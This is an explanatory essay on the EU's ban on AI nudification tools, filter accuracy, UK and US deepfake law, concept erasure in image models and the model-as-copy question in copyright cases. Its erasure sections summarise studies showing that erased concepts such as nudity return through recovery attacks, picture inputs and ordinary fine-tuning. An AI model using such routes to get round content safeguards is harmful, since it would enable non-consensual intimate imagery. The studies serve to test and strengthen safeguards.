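On 9 January 2026, X began allowing only paying subscribers to generate pictures through Grok's replies. This made users easier to trace but did not address whether the women in the photographs had consented. Five days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok with photographs of themselves and their colleagues found that it still sometimes produced sexualised pictures, even when they wrote in the prompt that the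 person had not consented.

X also knew which account had posted a photograph and which account was asking for the edit, information that a stand-alone image model lacks. If the two accounts differed, X could have refused any request to remove clothing. This rule would miss some abuse, because people post photographs of their friends and can upload a copy of someone else's picture as their own. But it doesn't require judging what the finished picture shows, and it would have stopped the most common form of the abuse.

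Regulators opened investigations under the EU's data protection law and its Digital Services Act, which covers platforms. At the time, the EU had no law aimed specifically at these tools. Euronews (2026) describes the law before the ban as a mix of rules on data protection, image rights, privacy and platform liability. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, told Euronews that there had been "a big lack of legal certainty".

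### What providers have to do

Under the ban, providers may not put a system on the market if its intended purpose is to make non-consensual intimate images. A system made for nude pictures of consenting people can remain lawful, but under recital 12, its provider should distribute it in a way that reliably collects consent and can demonstrate that consent was given.

The second rule covers general image generators not intended for abuse. It applies if the system's design or abilities make the unlawful output "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible" without significant technical modification. The provider must then have "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent the output, and must correct any misuse that people observe or report. After the events on X, a company that lets users edit photographs of people would struggle to argue that such misuse was unforeseeable.

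Recital 12 suggests measures at every stage:

- cleaning the training data
- training the system to refuse
- designing safe prompts, and checking users' prompts while the system runs
- controlling, classifying and filtering outputs
- restricting use and detecting abuse
- letting people report pictures, and acting on the reports

The list is open-ended, so a provider could count concept erasure even though it isn't listed. Measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the output or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. They also have to withstand foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider who tested only the word "nude" would have a weak case, because ordinary paraphrases can bring back an erased concept.

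A second duty took effect on the same day. Generators that were on the EU market before August 2026 must now mark their output as AI-generated in a machine-readable form (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). The mark can help a platform find synthetic pictures, but it doesn't show whether anyone consented to them.

### A filter on ten million pictures

To see what "reliably prevent" might mean in practice, suppose a service generates 10 million pictures a day and 0.1% of them are unlawful. Its filter catches 95% of the unlawful pictures and wrongly blocks 1% of the lawful ones.

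| | Unlawful pictures | Lawful pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 9,500 | 99,900 |
| Let through | 500 | 9,890,100 |

The filter misses 500 unlawful pictures a day, or about 180,000 a year. It also blocks more than ten lawful pictures for every unlawful one. If $s$ is the share of unlawful pictures that the filter catches, $f$ the share of lawful ones that it blocks, and $\pi$ the share of all pictures that are unlawful, then the share of blocked pictures that really are unlawful is

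$$\frac{s\pi}{s\pi + f(1-\pi)}$$

Here that comes to about 9%. If unlawful pictures were ten times rarer, it would be about 1% with the same filter.

Information from outside the picture can greatly reduce the number of lawful pictures a filter blocks. Suppose all the unlawful pictures are among the one million that users make by uploading a photograph of a person. If the service runs the filter only on those, it wrongly blocks 9,900 pictures instead of 99,900 and catches just as many unlawful ones.

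A filter can also require several conditions at once, which is much easier than erasing a combination from a model. For example, a service could block a picture only if one program detects a real person's photograph in the upload and another detects intimate parts in the result. But a miss by either program lets the picture through. If the first catches 97% of its cases and the second 98%, and their errors are unrelated, together they catch about 95%. Even if both programs made no errors, they would block the performer's own portrait, because neither has information about consent. The service would need a record of her agreement to allow it.

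### A vague standard or a flexible one

The EU's text sets no acceptable failure rate, so it is unclear whether 500 misses a day would be good enough. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, while the recital accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood, and these are not obviously the same standard. The term "reproducible" is also unclear. If a prompt produces an unlawful picture once in 10,000 attempts, a determined user can reproduce it with a simple script, but an ordinary user almost certainly won't.

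The objection to the standard is that a provider can't be sure in advance that it complies, and the possible fine is up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A cautious company may therefore block far more than the law requires. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on the day the ban took effect. The consultation on them runs until 8 January 2027, so companies had to comply before they had a final official explanation of the standard. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) describes the draft as a supplement to existing guidelines on prohibited AI practices.

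The argument for flexibility is that a company could easily meet a fixed target without protecting anyone. If filters had to catch 95% of unlawful pictures, the result would depend on which pictures the tester used and which detector counted them. A company could pass with simple prompts and fail badly with harder ones. The right measures also differ between a hospital's anatomy program and an editing button on a social network, and they change as users find new ways around them. Under Recital 14, proportionality also means that providers of general systems need only reasonable and adequate measures, not perfect ones.

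A flexible standard is probably better, but it needs clear examples. The final guidelines would help most if they described how to test a system, including how many attempts to make and whether to count misses per thousand requests or per day. These two counts can give very different results, because a very large service with an excellent filter may still harm more people than a small one with a poor filter.

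The fine is less of a threat to small companies than the headline figure suggests because, as Jarovsky points out, small and medium-sized enterprises face the lower of the two limits. A nudification app with a turnover of €500,000 would risk a fine of at most €35,000, though its owner might also face criminal prosecution.

Enforcement also depends on national authorities. While the ban was still going through the legislature, Tech Policy Press' *EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear* reported that only eight member states had designated a market surveillance authority. A regulator in Luxembourg said its staff had the skills to enforce the AI Act but not yet the legal power. The Commission's AI Office shares responsibility for enforcement, and individuals can complain to the authorities or go to court.

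### Models that anyone can download

The standard is hardest to apply to open models, because the provider loses control once people have downloaded them. It can release a safer version, but can't make anyone use it. A company that runs its model on its own website, by contrast, can watch for abuse and change its filter quickly. Under Recital 12, the corrections a provider has to make when people get around its safeguards depend on how it released the system, and the recital gives open-source releases as an example.

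In *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, Alexandersson (2026), writing for the Swedish internet-freedom site Femte juli, explains that the AI Act's usual exception for open source does not apply to banned practices. Someone who modifies a general model and offers a finished system for undressing people may therefore fall under the ban. Alexandersson finds it much less obvious that publishing the model's parameters alone would count, because the ban refers to AI systems.

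It is similarly unclear whether installing an add-on counts as a "significant technical modification." A user can give an open model a new ability by downloading a small file and selecting it from a menu. This takes no skill, although the add-on's maker had to train it. If regulators count this as a significant modification, add-ons pose little legal risk to the original developer. If they don't, the developer may have to anticipate what add-ons other people will make, and erasing nudity from the model before release would at least make sexual add-ons harder to build.

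### British and American rules

Britain has made the same conduct a crime and has separate offences for the tools. In England and Wales, new offences of creating an intimate fake of an adult, or asking someone else to create one, took effect on 6 February 2026, according to *What is the Law on Explicit Deepfakes in the UK?*, a guide by the law firm Lawtons. According to Holder, a partner at another firm, KANGS, a "purported intimate image" has to look like a real photo or video of someone who seems to be an adult and is in an intimate state. These correspond roughly to the EU's first three conditions. Creating such an image is not an offence if the person consented or the maker reasonably believed that they had.

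The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (October 2026) gives police guidance on further offences involving tools that create or share fake intimate images, under sections 66I to 66L of the Sexual Offences Act 2003. A rule about tools has a practical advantage over a rule about pictures, because investigators can examine what a program does and how its maker advertises it without first finding a victim.

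The US Take It Down Act criminalizes publishing intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. It does not require the makers of image generators to prevent such images.

| Law | Who has to act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU ban | Providers and users of AI systems | Before release, and when someone uses the system |
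| UK offences on creating images | People who make or request them | When they make or request the image |
| UK offences on generators | People who make or supply the tools | Before anyone has to find a picture |
| US Take It Down Act | Publishers and platforms | After publication, within 48 hours of a request |

The American approach largely solves the problem of missing information, because the person who complains identifies herself, points to the picture and states that she did not consent. The platform can then act on facts that no filter could find in the pixels. But somebody has to see the picture before anyone can complain. A false complaint can also remove a lawful picture, and the Act doesn't require platforms to let the person who posted it object.

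Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, note that Britain now also has a 48-hour removal rule, while the EU sets no fixed deadline. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament and linked 50 of them, 46 women and four men, to deepfake pornography. The sites hosted manipulated pictures of only eight members, all women. For 22, pages with their biography or official portrait linked to AI generation tools. Many of the other results were search listings or requests on forums.

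Removing pictures probably isn't enough, since a visitor could follow the links to tools and make a new one in minutes. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to apply its ban to those gateway pages and to the misuse of open models, and to impose duties on app stores, payment companies and web hosts. They also want search engines to drop every result from a website the authorities have seized. In their audit, search engines still listed pages about 26 members from sites that were no longer online.

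## Erasing from the model and blocking the output

Taking down an unlawful picture does not change the model that generated it. To prevent similar pictures, a developer can edit the model, put a filter around it, or train a new model on different data. Which of these is enough depends largely on whether the law restricts what the model contains or only what it produces.

### Five mismatches

Bogen and colleagues list five mismatches between what people want from removal or suppression and what the methods can do. Each has a simple example:

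- Suppressing an output doesn't remove the training data. A model that no longer draws a woman may still have learned from photographs that she asked the company to delete.
- Removing training data doesn't guarantee that the output disappears. A model retrained without a certain phone number can still produce it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like.
- A model is not the same thing as its outputs. If a user's prompt includes someone's age and address, the model may infer that person's illness from what it learned about similar people.
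- An output is not the same thing as its use. A harmless portrait can become part of a fraud.
- Both approaches have side effects. Erasing Pikachu made some models worse at drawing bananas.

Tests of erasure often run into the third mismatch because researchers prompt the edited model and infer from the images what remains in its parameters.

### What a filter has to recognise

A filter must learn to recognize Spider-Man before it can block images of him. If a company deletes every picture of Spider-Man, retrains its generator, and adds a filter in case the new model draws him anyway, the filter's developers will need the pictures the company just deleted. Bogen and colleagues conclude that it may be infeasible to remove all information about Spider-Man from the whole system, even if the generator no longer contains any.

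A studio might not mind a company keeping a classifier that recognises its work, since the classifier can't generate images. The conflict between erasing and blocking is sharper in privacy cases. Facebook once asked people to upload the intimate pictures they wanted kept off the site, so that it could recognise and remove them. A digital fingerprint of one photograph can catch copies of that file, but blocking newly generated fakes of a woman requires some record of her face, so a company can't easily erase her likeness and still block the fakes.

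A filter also works only where someone runs it, and people who download an open model can leave it out.

### Whether the erased concept is gone

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani et al., 2025) distinguishes two ways erasure could work. In avoidance, the edit redirects the prompt, but the model can still draw the concept if guided to it another way. In destruction, the edit makes the model unlikely to draw the concept whatever the input.

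They erased ten objects and three styles, one at a time, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with seven methods. Four of the methods appeared in earlier sections. Of the other three, gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept, task vectors train it towards the concept and then shift the parameters the opposite way, and STEREO trains it to resist attempts to recover the concept. People who try to bring back an erased concept often succeed, so the table includes the more successful of two such attempts. For the next column, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model ran the rest. Each figure is the percentage of pictures in which a classifier recognised the concept.

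| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompt | Erased concept, deliberate recovery | Erased concept, picture already begun | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4 | 71 | 62 | 75 |
| ESD-x | 4 | 66 | 55 | 71 |
| RECE | 4 | 58 | 45 | 72 |
| ESD-u | 1 | 32 | 37 | 70 |
| Task vectors | 2 | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| Gradient ascent | 1 | 7 | 3 | 52 |
| STEREO | 0 | 6 | 21 | 53 |

All seven methods appear to work with an ordinary prompt, but their results differ on the other tests. The three that best resisted deliberate attempts to recover the concept also did the most damage to unrelated concepts. A developer who wants the concept removed, and not just avoided, must therefore apparently accept more damage to other concepts.

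An unfinished picture from the original model already contains some of the concept, so a high score in that column doesn't prove that the edited model retains it. But every edited model started from the same kind of unfinished picture, and their scores ranged from 3% to 62%, so most of that gap must come from differences between the edited models.

A model that passes one test of erasure may fail another, so failing to find a concept is only weak evidence that the model has lost it. The task-vector model resisted deliberate recovery well, but when Lu, Kriplani and colleagues covered part of *The Starry Night*, the model filled the gap with a recognisable version of the painting. A further test recovered images of churches from edited models after both recovery attempts had failed.

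### Inputs other than text

Many people now start from a picture instead of a text prompt. Weng, Liao and colleagues (2025) tested two such inputs in *M-ErasureBench*. One is a word vector learned from reference pictures, which personalisation tools use. The other is an existing picture converted back into noise, which editing tools use. They erased ten ordinary classes, such as airplanes and cats, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used an object detector to count how often each class reappeared.

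| Input | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt | 26.5% | 18.5% | 15.0% |
| Learned vector | 91.1% | 90.4% | 56.0% |
| Existing picture, with an empty prompt | 92.9% | 94.9% | 94.4% |

The second and third rows assume access to the edited model's parameters. When the inputs came from the original model instead, the learned vectors brought back the concept in 41%, 36% and 12% of pictures, and existing pictures brought it back in 57%, 95% and 79%.

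Weng and colleagues conclude that erasure mainly disrupts the link between words and pictures. Their results for learned vectors support this, but the last row is weaker evidence, because a user who supplies a picture of an airplane and gets an airplane back has provided much of the information. To tell how much came from the model, they would have needed to test a model trained without airplanes. The distinction may not matter much to a company with an editing tool, because its customers get the picture either way.

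They also built a repair called IRECE, which uses attention maps to find where the concept is forming in the unfinished picture and replaces those areas with fresh noise. It cut the figures in the last row to between 35% and 54%. The attention maps can come from the original, unedited model. In that case, the company has to keep a model that can still draw airplanes to protect the edited model, which is meant to be unable to draw them.

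### After ordinary fine-tuning

Later training can also undo an erasure unintentionally. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) erased nudity, Van Gogh's style or guns from Stable Diffusion 1.5. They then used DreamBooth to train each edited model for 200 steps on four photographs of a dog, as a customer might do to get pictures of a pet. The table shows how often ordinary test prompts produced the erased concept before and after this training.

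| Method | Nudity before | Nudity after | Van Gogh before | Van Gogh after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 44% | 50% | 2% | 8% |
| UCE | 28% | 54% | 2% | 2% |
| FMN | 52% | 83% | 32% | 40% |
| SPM | 44% | 58% | 42% | 50% |
| Co-Erasing | 2% | 30% | 2% | 8% |
| ResAlign | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% |
| SHACE | 2% | 6% | 0% | 4% |

Nudity rebounded strongly for several methods, guns rebounded less, and Van Gogh's style hardly rebounded. With ESD, for example, the figure for guns rose from 2% to 24%. The nudity figures count all nine of NudeNet's labels, so some of the nudity rebound may come from bare arms.

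SHACE, Li and colleagues' own method, keeps fixed the 30 attention heads (small units within the attention layers) that change least during fine-tuning, and makes the erasure edit elsewhere. After the dog training, guns returned in 6% of cases with this protection and 34% without it. Protecting 30 random heads worked equally well on ordinary prompts, at 4%, so limiting the edit seems to matter more there than which heads are protected. Choosing the heads carefully did help against deliberate recovery, which succeeded in 16% of cases instead of 42%.

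ResAlign and SHACE show that erasure can survive ordinary customisation, though Li and colleagues say that no current method guarantees protection against deliberate relearning. A developer's test results at release may therefore be poor evidence of how customers' modified versions behave. Under the EU's safeguard standard, it could matter whether customising a model with four dog photographs counts as a significant technical modification.

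### Song lyrics in Munich

The difference between erasing content from a model and blocking it in the output matters in court because the law can apply to the model as well as to what customers see. In November 2025, two courts considered whether a trained model is a copy of the works it was trained on, and they reached different results.

The Munich case concerned nine German songs, including Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer" and Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". GEMA, the German collecting society for music, showed that ChatGPT reproduced large parts of the lyrics in response to simple questions. According to Chambers' *The historic ruling of the Regional Court in Munich*, OpenAI replied that its models reflect statistical patterns and do not store specific texts.

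The court sided with GEMA on 11 November. Meese (2025), in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*, explains that the court found two acts of reproduction, one in the model and another when the chatbot delivered the lyrics. On this view, a model contains a work if its parameters reliably reproduce it, even if the work has no file of its own. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* mentions that the probabilities of the memorised tokens, or pieces of words, were often close to 100%.

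OpenAI also relied on the exception for text and data mining, which lets people copy works to analyse them. The court accepted that the exception can cover copies made while assembling training data, but held that it does not cover memorisation. According to the law firm CMS, the court reasoned that the model had taken in the lyrics themselves, not just abstract information about them. The court also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the argument that only users were responsible.

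Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) reports that GEMA won an injunction, information and damages, but lost a claim that ChatGPT had violated the authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. According to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*, the order bars OpenAI from reproducing the lyrics or storing them on infrastructure in Germany. A good output filter might satisfy the ban on reproduction, but not the ban on storage, because it leaves the model unchanged.

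OpenAI appealed, and the appeal was still pending at the end of July 2026, according to *KI-Urteil* (2026). By then the same Munich chamber had ruled similarly against Suno, a music generator, over six songs including "Rasputin" and "Forever Young", though that ruling was not final either. Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *KI und Urheberrechte* reports that the presiding judge, Elke Schwager, said copyright could not vanish between training on a song and recognisably playing it back.

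### Photographs in London

Getty Images sued Stability AI in the High Court in London over photographs used to train Stable Diffusion. By the end of the trial, Getty had dropped much of its copyright case. It dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK, and the claim about outputs because Stability had blocked the prompts in question, which was the remedy Getty would have sought.

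The remaining claim concerned the model. British law restricts importing and distributing an "infringing copy", even one made abroad. Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was such a copy because making it in Britain would have involved infringement. The judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a file of parameters, can be an infringing copy, but held that it must actually be a copy, and that a model that has never stored the photographs is not one. In the Ostfriesen-Zeitung article's summary of the reasoning, the model learned from the photographs without storing them.

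Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The two rulings involved different facts, so they conflict less than the headlines suggest. In GEMA's case, the model output lyrics almost word for word. Getty's argument didn't depend on any photograph remaining in the parameters, so the London court didn't have to decide the legal consequences when one does. Stable Diffusion has memorised a small number of pictures, and a case about one of those would be closer to GEMA's. The courts still disagree about how to describe a model, and neither appeal court has settled the question.

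### The argument that the files are in the model

The fullest argument for the Munich view predates the ruling. In *The Files Are in the Computer* (2024), A. Feder Cooper and James Grimmelmann say that a model has memorised a training item if it is possible to reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that item. They argue that such a model is a copy under US law, which defines copies as objects from which a work can be perceived "either directly or with the aid of a machine or device".

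Cooper and Grimmelmann's argument implies that the copying happens during training, so a chatbot that recites a song already contained a copy of it. They accept that a developer can design a system that rarely shows users memorised material, but this doesn't remove the material from the model. They also stress that most learning is not memorisation, so their argument doesn't imply that every model is a copy of all its training data.

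Under their definition, a model is still a copy if concept erasure only blocks the route from a name to a memorised painting, because the painting can still be reconstructed. But the definition needs a limit on how much help the user may give, since a sufficiently detailed input can describe any picture, in which case the copy is in the input. Haviv and colleagues' comparison with an encrypted PDF, described earlier, raises the related objection that a work nobody can read may not be a copy. Bogen and colleagues likewise suggest that it could matter legally whether only atypical, adversarial use exposes the material.

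The erasure studies can't settle this, because they mostly measured whether a kind of object or a style came back. If a model generates cats again after erasure, that doesn't make its pictures copies of any particular photograph of a cat. The studies can't settle the question for characters either, because the Snoopy problem means a model might produce infringing pictures of a character without itself being a copy in Cooper and Grimmelmann's sense.

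### Which remedy fits which duty

A court or regulator could order a company to delete material from its model, forbid it to produce certain outputs, or require reasonable efforts to prevent them. The table compares these duties with four measures a company might take.

| Measure | Order to delete | Ban on outputs | Reasonable efforts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the material | Best fit, if the company finds every copy | Not enough alone, since other data may teach the same thing | Often more than a court would expect |
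| Editing the parameters | Doubtful, since the material may remain | Helps, but other inputs may get around it | Useful if the company tests it realistically |
| Filtering prompts and outputs | No effect on the model | Best fit while the company runs the model | Usually expected |
| Notice and takedown | No effect on the model | Acts only after someone finds the picture | Useful alongside a filter |

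In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete facial recognition models it had developed with users' photographs. That remedy was drastic but simple to check. It is harder to define what it would mean to delete one person from a model. Bogen and colleagues ask whether a request to remove someone's photographs should cover family pictures, or pictures in which that person is only in the background.

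Deadlines are another problem. California's privacy law gives a business 45 days to answer a deletion request, extendable to 90, and a company can't retrain a large model for each request. It could collect requests and retrain periodically. Some training procedures reduce the retraining needed, but a developer has to adopt them before training the original model.

A filter is better suited to complying with a ban on outputs, though a single failure may breach the ban. Europe may be moving towards such a ban. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested Google could be liable when answers from its Gemini chatbot infringe copyright. Such opinions do not bind the court.

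Notice and takedown suits AI generators less well than websites. In US copyright law, it protects companies that store material for their users, and it is doubtful that this protection covers images that a company's own model generates.

### When imperfect suppression is enough

The law often accepts imperfect suppression. In 2019 the EU's highest court ruled that when someone exercised the right to have search results about them delisted, Google had to remove the links from the European versions of its search engine. Where necessary, it also had to take measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" European users from reaching the links through a search for the person's name. Google didn't have to delete the underlying data or make the links impossible to find.

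Bogen and colleagues think judges and regulators should take a similar approach to AI models. A company that removed the data it could find and took reasonable steps to suppress related outputs might then avoid a large fine, even if the model still produced something similar. They compare generators with personal computers. Nobody has managed to build a computer that people can use for everything except breaking the law. In practice, requiring perfect suppression would mean requiring a much less useful model.

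Blocking infringing output can help a developer defend against a copyright claim, even when the model itself may contain copies. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's language models had memorised the plaintiffs' books, and still found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use. The plaintiffs hadn't alleged that any infringing copy reached users, and Anthropic had filters to prevent it. Alsup said that infringing outputs would have made it a different case.

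### When the model is the copy

If the model is itself an unlawful copy and no exception applies, however, each stored copy of the parameters and each download is a potential infringement. Even a perfect output filter would not help, because the infringement does not depend on anyone generating an image. Similarly, if a company had no right to train on a person's photographs, her objection to that use stands even if the model never produces an image of her.

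Editing the parameters might help in principle, since it changes the alleged copy itself. But the company would have to show that the work was gone. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues tested seven erasure methods, and all of them looked successful until the researchers tried something other than an ordinary prompt. A rights holder's expert could run similar tests on the edited model. If the model is open, even a successful edit doesn't change the versions people have already downloaded.

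Retraining is a more convincing answer, but it is out of proportion to a dispute over nine songs, and courts may hesitate to order it. Bogen and colleagues expect similar hesitation over requests to delete one person's data, where destroying the whole model would be extreme. GEMA wants Suno and other AI companies to buy licences, which would make the copy in the model lawful without anyone having to find it.
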